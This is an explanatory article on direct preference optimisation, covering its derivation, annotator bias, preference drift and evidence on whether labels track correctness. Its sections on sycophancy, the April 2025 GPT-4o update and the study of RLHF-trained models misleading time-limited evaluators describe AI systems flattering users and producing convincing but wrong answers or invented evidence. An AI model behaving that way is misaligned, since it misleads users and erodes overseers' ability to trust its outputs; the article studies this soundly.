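# Annotator bias and preference drift in direct preference optimisation, and whether learned preferences track ground truth

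## What does direct preference optimisation (DPO) learn from, and what would count as ground truth?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. A person reads a prompt and two candidate answers and records which answer is better. Training then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train ChatGPT and other early chat assistants.

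Both methods exist because a model that has only learned to continue human text reproduces the bad along with the good. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population holds. Developers want the model to recognise the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers. Training therefore needs information about which answers are better, and people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In DPO, all of that information comes from the recorded choices. The mathematics doesn't establish whether those choices are a good guide to what is true, safe or worth saying.

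### Making a preference dataset

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how one public dataset was made. A team at NVIDIA took prompts that real users had typed to chatbots. For each prompt, two different models from a pool of 17 each wrote a response. Three to five annotators (people who compare or rate model responses to produce training data) then judged each pair independently. They used a six-point scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", could also reject both responses, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Those judging science questions needed a relevant degree, and those judging code needed work experience in software engineering.

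Annotators follow guidelines when they judge answers. For code, Wang and colleagues asked them to consider, besides the standard criteria, whether a snippet had enough comments and followed an established style. They could search the internet to check a claim but could not consult a language model. The guidelines for an earlier dataset in the same series told annotators to judge the substance of a response, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that only 5.9% of their written justifications mentioned stylistic factors and 1.4% mentioned sycophantic ones, such as similarity to the prompt. This is weak evidence that guidance works, because the reason an annotator gives may not be the real cause of the choice.

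Wang and colleagues then discarded any pair that at least one annotator had marked as having no valid response. For each remaining pair, they kept the three scores that agreed most closely, dropped the pair if those scores were still more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them. The 40,476 pairs left show high agreement, with a weighted Cohen's κ of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. The team rightly attributes this partly to the filtering, since removing disagreement raises measured agreement. High agreement also doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because three annotators can make the same mistake.

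Scores for general, science and coding prompts cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while scores for multilingual prompts cluster around a tie. A different contractor supplied the annotators for the multilingual prompts, and Wang and colleagues suspect that one contractor trained its annotators, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger verdicts. Easier prompts could also explain the difference. In either case, the score on a pair may depend on things other than the two responses.

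Standard DPO trains on preference labels, which record which of two responses to the same prompt was chosen, but not how strongly it was preferred.

### From choices to rewards

To learn from choices, a training method needs a theory of how people choose. DPO and most RLHF systems use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference:

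P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic curve. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Under this model, an annotator who picks the worse response has made a random error, and such errors become rarer as the gap grows.

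Because the predicted preference depends only on the gap between two responses' rewards, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards lead to the same trained model, so this does no harm in training. But it means that a label doesn't show how good either response is in absolute terms, and a choice between two excellent answers can look exactly like a choice between two dangerous ones.

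RLHF applies the Bradley–Terry model in stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes them for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The contractors then ranked outputs from the resulting models, and the researchers trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusted the language model to write responses that the reward model scored highly.

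The last stage has a brake on it. Write π for the model in training and π₀ for the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training. The objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) over the model's own responses − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over responses that π writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The constant β sets the price of parting. Without the penalty, the model could wander off into text where the reward model has no data behind its scores, or collapse into a few high-scoring stock answers.

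### How the reward model disappears

DPO starts from this same objective and solves it algebraically. The derivation has four steps, which Lambert works through line by line in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF.

The first is to find the best possible policy. Putting the penalty inside the average turns the objective into the average of r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]. Dividing by −β turns maximising into minimising, and what has to be small is the average of

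log[ π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β)) ]

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum repairs that. The sum is the normalising constant, Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β), and since it does not depend on π, it has no effect on which π is best. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the solution is

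π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy is the reference policy with the probability of each response multiplied by a factor that grows with the response's reward. A smaller β makes this factor grow faster.

On its own this formula is of little practical use, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could conceivably write. The second move is to turn it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

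r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Third, put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model for a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. The model needs only the difference between their rewards. Both contain the same term β log Z(x), because both answer the same prompt, and subtraction removes it:

r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) = β log[π(y_c|x) / π₀(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x) / π₀(y_r|x)]

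Everything on the right is now something a computer can work out, by asking two language models for the probability of two given texts. The fourth move is ordinary statistics: choose the π that makes the recorded labels most probable. That means minimising, on average over the dataset, the DPO loss

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_c|x) / π₀(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x) / π₀(y_r|x)] )

The quantity β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] is the implicit reward of a response. It replaces the score that a separately trained reward model would give. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, every reward function the Bradley–Terry model allows has an equivalent that some policy can express in this form. This includes reward functions that mix quality with a preference for long answers.

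Suppose β = 0.1 for a single pair, a value that Rafailov and colleagues tried and that appears in the training configuration of *Beyond Preferences* (2026). Partway through training, the log-ratio to the reference policy is +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. The chosen response is then about 7.4 times as probable as it was at the start, and the rejected one has fallen to 37% of its original probability. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, a gap of 0.3. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers the chosen response is σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574, about 0.554. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, so the prediction was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693. With the same log-ratios as in the partway example but the opposite annotator label, the loss would be 0.854.

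Despite these large changes in probability, the prediction is only slightly better than a coin flip. Reaching 90% would take a reward gap of 2.2, which at β = 0.1 means a difference of 22 between the log-ratios. The loss depends only on the reward gap, so log-ratios of −1 and −4, which also give a gap of 0.3, would produce the same loss even though both responses would be less probable than before.

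Each update has a weight of one minus the predicted preference, here 0.426, so updates shrink as the prediction approaches the label. If many annotators judged this same pair and 57.4% of them chose the first response, the opposing updates would balance at the gap of 0.3. With a 50–50 split they would balance at a gap of zero, which leaves the relative odds of the two responses where the reference policy had them. So if half the annotators hold the misconception, as half the population does, and vote accordingly, their labels carry no information about which answer is true.

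### DPO beside RLHF, and where it stands in 2026

RLHF and DPO share an objective but use the labels differently. In RLHF, the reward model scores new responses that the language model writes during training, including responses unlike any the annotators saw. DPO trains offline on a fixed set of labels, with no new labels for the responses the model produces as it changes. This makes training stable, and it takes little compute. In Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time with GPT-4 as judge, compared with 57% for PPO.

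Later work suggests that training on a fixed dataset limits DPO. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways, using a reward model to rank responses to ordinary user requests. Offline DPO raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following with a GPT-4 judge, from 27.3% to 53.2%. An online version, which builds new pairs from the model's latest responses at every step, reached 83.1%, compared with 75.2% for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both versions of DPO use the same loss function, so the loss function was not what held the offline version back.

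Published recipes suggest that the leading laboratories had largely moved away from DPO by 2026. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe a typical open recipe from 2024 as SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. None of the 2026 recipes they outline, including those for Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, lists DPO as a stage. These recipes use reinforcement learning and distillation from specialist models instead. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one.

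DPO remains in use in open-weight and smaller-scale work. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (September 2026) describes offline DPO straight after SFT, while *Ministral 3* (2026) and the *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describe online versions. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum 2's developers skipped preferences at the reinforcement learning stage because a program could check the answer to every training prompt, which let them avoid a noisy reward model. Developers who have a direct test of correctness tend to use it. Preference data matters most where no such test exists, as with a request for an engaging story, but the labels are also hard to check in those cases.

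Human annotators have also become rarer. Lambert notes that most modern DPO uses labels from a strong language model. Some pairs involve no judgement. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers paired responses of clearly different quality. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 125,000 such pairs, in which the chosen response came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. DPO's mathematics is the same whoever or whatever supplies the label. An AI judge has its own biases, and Wang and colleagues mention GPT-4's known preference for its own answers.

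### Four things a label might stand for

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that averages a list of numbers. Response A has a comment on every line but crashes when the list is empty. Response B has no comments but handles the empty list correctly. The annotator, who has forty more pairs to label, picks A.

That click is the label. The annotator's stable preference is how often she would choose each function if she saw the same pair many times afresh, for example A eight times in ten. More labels of the same kind give a better estimate of that rate, but not of her informed preference, which is what she would choose after running both functions on an empty list. She might then choose B every time. B is correct regardless of what anyone prefers, because it returns the right result and A does not.

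An informed preference can also differ from what is good. An annotator may understand perfectly that a harmful script harvests strangers' private messages and still rank it above a refusal because it does what the prompt asked, so better information would not change the label.

The meaning of "ground truth" shifts among these. Rafailov and colleagues use it for the hidden reward that generates annotators' choices, which falls under stable preference. In their experiment on film reviews it means the output of a sentiment classifier, and in a test on news articles it means the summaries that came with the dataset. None of these is truth in the everyday sense, and a proof that DPO recovers the ground-truth reward is a proof about recovering preferences.

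Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns GPT-3 to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. Fine-tuning on those preferences produced InstructGPT, which gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test called TruthfulQA, but still made up facts. Preferences and correctness therefore overlap, but how much they overlap has to be measured case by case.

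### What can change, and what only wobbles

An annotator who judges the pair of functions differently on Monday and Thursday is being inconsistent. Inconsistency has no lasting direction, so averaging enough answers removes it. Preference drift is a lasting, directional change over time in which responses annotators prefer. If annotators chose the heavily commented function 80% of the time in one year and 30% two years later, and the figure stayed there, averaging the two periods would give 55%, which describes neither. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) lists new information, social influence and changes in who is answering as possible causes of drift. A change in who is answering can shift the labels without anyone changing their mind, and so can new guidelines.

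Researchers also speak of a model "drifting" from its reference policy during training. This is separate from preference drift. It happens within a training run, β restrains it, and it occurs even if annotators' preferences never change. "Departure from the reference policy" is a better name for it.

### What DPO takes for granted

The derivation yields a loss to minimise for any set of labels. Interpreting the result as a measure of quality requires further assumptions, each corresponding to something missing from the formula r(x, y).

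DPO has no variable for the annotator, so it models all 6,400 people behind a dataset like *HelpSteer3-Preference* as sharing one reward function. If half of them strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other, the fitted reward gap between the two responses is zero, the same as if everyone were indifferent.

The Bradley–Terry model also has no separate term for bias. It allows annotators to err, but only at random, and less often as the gap in reward between two responses widens. If annotators lean towards some attribute unrelated to quality, and this bias does not cancel out across them, the model cannot treat it as error. The bias becomes part of the reward, and DPO then trains the language model towards it.

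DPO also doesn't account for when each label was collected. It gives a label from four years ago the same weight as one from last week, as if both measured the same unchanging preference. Son and colleagues point out that if preferences changed between those dates, the change appears in the data as label noise.

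## Do annotators prefer what is true and good?

DPO trains a model towards any bias its annotators share, so it matters how often they choose the worse response and whether their mistakes tend to favour the same kinds of response.

To measure whether annotators prefer what is true and good, researchers need a check that doesn't depend on the annotators' preferences, such as a known answer, a program's test suite, or a slower review by someone who has the facts. They have mostly run such checks on questions with right answers. There is less evidence on whether annotators prefer what is good in a wider sense, because the check is then usually the moral judgement of another person or a language model.

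### Agreement with the user's view

A chatbot is sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or warranted. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. Claude 1.3, for instance, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer. All five assistants had been trained with human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in that feedback.

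They took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful response for Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more assertive and which fitted the user's beliefs better. The researchers then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from those features:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

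Each φ is +1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and each α is that feature's weight, fitted to the data. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the difference in reward written as a weighted sum. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic trained on the same data.

With other features equal, crowdworkers were more likely to choose a response that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. This match was consistently one of the strongest predictors of their choice, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, but GPT-4 assigned the truthfulness scores, so they are a weak check on the crowdworkers.

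Sharma and colleagues' second test was a firmer check on whether people prefer the truth. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. One response corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed with the user. To make the agreeing response as persuasive as they could, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true.

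The crowdworkers in this test did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so they had no pride at stake. When they chose the false response, its argument more likely convinced them than flattered them.

The researchers also scored the pairs with the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on a mixture of human and AI judgements. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing response above the explained correction 45% of the time. It scored the agreeing response above a correction without an explanation for 95% of all the misconceptions. The second figure is weaker evidence of a bias towards agreement than it seems, because the unexplained correction was also less detailed than the agreeing response.

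Later work has confirmed that preferred responses are more agreeable on average, but suggests a different interpretation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the point that agreement is often right, as when a user states a true fact. The study therefore used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to score each response from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation).

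They applied this to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public type their own prompts and vote between two models' responses. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries choose among four responses. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

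| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Many pairs were tied. Among the rest, annotators chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The researchers also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found more sycophancy in preferred than in rejected responses across four datasets, though the differences were again small.

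In HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues studied, annotators favour agreement much more strongly when the user is factually right than when the user makes an invalid moral claim. This weakens the idea that annotators simply like flattery, but it doesn't refute the earlier regression, which compared responses with truthfulness held equal. The newer figures don't control for other differences between the two responses, so the more agreeable one might also be longer or politer.

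Chatbot Arena is the exception. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, such as a bad justification for how they had treated someone, voters favoured the more validating response by 23.4 points. Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, while the HH-RLHF crowdworkers were only asked to imagine that they had written the prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this difference in role may explain the contrast, although the prompts, models and people also differ between the datasets.

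The stakes of the claim made no consistent difference either. The lean towards agreement was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points versus 7.8), but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5).

The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test items, and results from two other language models pointed in the same overall direction. But whether a moral claim is invalid is partly a matter of opinion, so the check behind the largest number in the table is the least certain one.

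### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' ratings contributed to the best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had noticed the problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

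OpenAI trains these updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In a shorter statement days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

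OpenAI's tests before release had not caught the problem. The new version did well on the standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though none named sycophancy as the reason. OpenAI decided to release it based on the users' response, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

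The new signal came from users rating single responses in their own conversations, and OpenAI used it in reinforcement learning alongside other rewards, so this was not a failure of DPO. DPO's annotators usually compare two responses to somebody else's prompt, under written guidelines, which gives them less reason to reward flattery. OpenAI also published no test separating the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes. Still, the case shows that users can prefer a version of a model that its developer, looking more closely, considers worse for them.

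### Confident errors, and what a closer reading finds

OpenAI's users and expert testers never rated the same set of responses, so we can't tell how much their judgments differed. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) more directly compared crowdworkers with people who read more carefully.

Their first experiment used 900 texts, most of them written by four language models: news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought important. A different group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text lowered it much less.

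People might simply care less about factual errors, or they might miss them. To find out, Hosking and colleagues had models write 1,500 more texts in different styles. Hidden instructions told a model to sound authoritative and persuasive, or cautious and unsure, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers then marked errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 examples themselves. These are the shares of texts in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

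| Style requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

When no style was requested, crowdworkers reported factual errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate, and for assertive texts at less than a tenth. Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts and the most in the cautious ones, whereas the researchers found twice as many in the assertive texts as in the cautious ones. Preference labels that followed the crowdworkers' impression of accuracy would therefore favour the less accurate style.

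Crowdworkers' overall quality scores also correlated with how assertive a text seemed, at 0.68. This correlation alone is weak evidence of bias, since better answers may also warrant more confidence.

Crowdworkers' errors seem to come partly from letting their general impression of a response affect their judgements of its particular qualities. Hosking and colleagues included some responses that had been written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false.

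This study provides some evidence, but not much, about how crowds and experts differ. The "experts" were the researchers, who had designed the experiment and knew what they expected to find. They read carefully but were not specialists in each topic. The 300 texts were divided among five styles, or about 60 per style, so the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% may amount to fewer than ten texts. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. All the models date from 2023 or earlier.

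The crowdworkers also had little time. Hosking and colleagues paid them £0.60 for each pair they checked for errors, and median pay was just over £13 an hour. That works out at less than three minutes to read two texts and check each for seven kinds of error. Differences in time and effort could explain much of the gap between the two groups.

### Answers that take too long to check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) built a time limit into their experiment. Evaluators judged whether a single answer was correct, rather than comparing two responses, and the researchers already knew whether it was correct.

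In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes to judge the model's answer. The correct answers came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers checked these verdicts against the tests that came with each problem, 34 on average. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

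The researchers collected evaluations before and after training the models with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT. The rewards were meant to imitate human judgement. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded the models for programs that passed the two easiest tests.

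| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers that evaluators accepted (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Incorrect answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed, but evaluators accepted more answers because the wrong ones had become more convincing. In the reading task, the trained model gave more consistent arguments and invented more believable evidence.

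In programming, the way evaluators test programs explains much of how they judge them. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two easiest official tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49). Verdicts from two people correlated at 0.63. After training, even incorrect programs could pass every test that an evaluator wrote. The programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on those tests.

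In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since cast doubt on the account of how the trained models became misleading. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all. Training under those conditions can't teach a model to answer correctly and can only reward it for sounding right.

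Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading task with the Arena reward, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason in steps before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains much, but not all, of the original result.

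The replication covered only one of the three set-ups and did not include new human evaluators. The programming task had similar faults, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect there. Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that common training software often cuts texts short, and that a reward model without the passage represents a person who has no time to check a long source.

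The reply doesn't successfully defend the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, because a developer who wanted correct answers would normally let the model read the passage. But the critique mostly doesn't affect the evidence about people, because the human evaluators did have the passage. Even before the disputed training, they were wrong more than 40% of the time, when guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time. Labels collected under such conditions would contain little information about which answer is correct and would mostly reflect which one sounds correct. Choosing between two responses might be somewhat easier, since one response can expose the other's mistake.

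### Where labels do track correctness

Annotators do noticeably better on other tasks. The 2025 study *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* tests them on long factual answers.

For that study, researchers had one model write two answers to the same prompt. They planted one to three errors, such as a wrong name, number or date, in one answer without changing its style, and corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other. Three annotators judged every pair. They called 18% of pairs a tie and otherwise picked the more accurate answer 76.8% of the time on average. About 63% of all judgements therefore favoured the accurate answer, and 19% favoured the altered one.

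*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a smaller test. Eight annotators each compared 12 pairs of conversations that ended in an answer, with the relevant source text beside them. They called 39 of the 96 comparisons a tie. In the other 57, they agreed with a separate correctness score 41 times, or 72% (95% confidence interval 59% to 82%). A language model produced that score, and the test was meant to check whether the score could be trusted, so the 16 disagreements could be the model's mistakes as easily as the annotators'.

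Annotators can catch some errors with almost no checking. When a response belonged to a different prompt, Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers gave it the lower rating more than 97% of the time. They also agreed with one another far more about whether a response was a refusal (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether it contained a factual error (0.64).

In the tasks where labels were accurate, annotators had enough time and material to find the difference that mattered. The fault was obvious, the source text was beside them, or the error was a specific detail. The planted-error study also gave both answers the same style, which removed most other reasons to prefer one. Sharma and colleagues added such reasons when they picked the most persuasive of 4,096 false answers, as did Hosking and colleagues when they asked for an authoritative tone. Wen and colleagues left the source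 in view but gave annotators too little time to read it.

Even in the favourable cases, annotators' choices disagreed with the check roughly a quarter of the time. For DPO, whether these mistakes follow a pattern matters more than how many there are. If annotators choose the accurate answer 77% of the time and their mistakes are random, the Bradley–Terry model still rewards accuracy, scoring the accurate answer about 1.2 higher than the other. If they make fewer mistakes but nearly always in favour of the more assertive answer, the fitted reward will increase with assertiveness.

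## Why does DPO take on the biases its annotators share?

The DPO loss uses two responses and a label showing which one the annotator chose, but not the reason for the choice. If an annotator picks a crashing function because every line has a comment, DPO raises its probability relative to the other function by the same amount as if she had picked it for being correct. The size of the update depends only on how strongly the model already predicted her choice.

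One mistaken label does little damage because DPO fits thousands of labels together. Individual mistakes offset one another, and the damage comes from whatever bias remains.

### Which errors cancel

Random errors weaken a preference without reversing it. Suppose annotators would choose the better of two responses 80% of the time, but fatigue makes them label a fifth of the pairs at random. The labels then favour the better response 74% of the time. The fitted reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05 but still favours the better response.

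Personal leanings can also cancel out if they oppose each other, such as when half the annotators favour heavily commented code and the other half dislike it just as strongly.

A bias that annotators share has no opposing votes to offset it. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, express this by giving each annotator a bias parameter. Annotator k judges a response as though its reward were

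r(x, y) + θₖ δ(x, y)

where δ is 1 if the response has some attribute, such as a particular kind of formatting, and 0 if it doesn't. They then split each θₖ into the average bias of all the annotators and that annotator's deviation from the average. The average part depends only on the prompt and the response, so it can merge with r(x, y), and the trained model can express it. The deviation depends on who is judging. A language model receives a prompt and no annotator, so it has no way to reproduce that part.

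DPO fits annotators' votes, so their average bias only roughly predicts what the model learns. In one of Ferrara and colleagues' simulated populations, the average bias towards an attribute was 1.13, but a third of the annotators leaned the other way on average. The population's votes between otherwise identical responses favoured the attribute by only 0.70. (Both figures are log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of choosing the response with the attribute divided by the chance of choosing the one without it.) An annotator with an extreme bias already votes the same way almost every time, so strengthening that bias adds few votes.

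### How a 60:40 lean becomes 98%

Take pairs of responses that are identical except that one has the attribute, and suppose annotators choose that one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap that produces this split is log(60/40), or 0.405. DPO's implicit reward is β times a log-ratio, so to reach a reward gap of 0.405 the log-ratios must differ by 0.405/β. At β = 0.1 that difference is 4.05, and the odds of the attribute grow by a factor of

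e^(0.405/0.1) = 1.5^10 ≈ 58

If the reference policy produces the attribute half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. The optimal policy's odds are then 58 to 1, so it produces the attribute about 98% of the time. The table gives the results for other leans, again at β = 0.1.

| Votes for the attribute | Reward gap | Odds multiplied by | Rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 2.2 | 69% |
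| 55% | 0.20 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 58 | 98% |
| 73% | 0.99 | about 21,000 | over 99.99% |

At β = 1 the model would produce the attribute 60% of the time, matching the votes. Dividing the reward gap by a smaller β amplifies the preference. Developers do this on purpose, because if annotators choose the accurate answer 60% of the time, developers want a model that is accurate far more often. But DPO applies the same multiplier to the annotators' liking for comments.

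The final rate also depends on the starting rate. If the reference policy produced the attribute only 1% of the time, multiplying its odds by 58 would raise the rate to 37%.

These figures describe an optimum that assumes unlimited training and a model that can set the probability of every response independently. Real models use the same parameters for all their responses, so a change that fits one pair can worsen the fit to another. Developers also use low learning rates and stop after one or a few passes through the data, which leaves the model closer to the reference policy than the formula predicts.

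### Unanimous labels

The Bradley–Terry model can fit a 60:40 split with a finite reward gap, but not a unanimous vote, because no finite gap gives a response a 100% chance of winning. The loss on a unanimous pair therefore keeps falling as the two log-ratios move further apart. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that the penalty for leaving the reference policy then stops working. If everyone prefers one response, DPO's optimum gives the other a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. A larger β normally keeps the model closer to the reference policy because the reward gap is divided by β, but dividing an infinite gap by β leaves it infinite.

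Preference datasets show far more agreement than exists among annotators. If only one annotator judged a pair, or the developers merged several votes into a majority verdict, the dataset records a unanimous preference even where the next ten annotators would have split six to four. In practice, the model can't fit each verdict separately, because similar pairs carry opposing labels and training soon ends. These limits then restrain the model more than β does.

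RLHF has another safeguard, its separately learned reward function. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) restates the argument that this function also regularises training, meaning that it discourages extreme solutions. A reward model that fits its labels imperfectly assigns finite scores even to pairs on which all annotators agree, so β can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference model.

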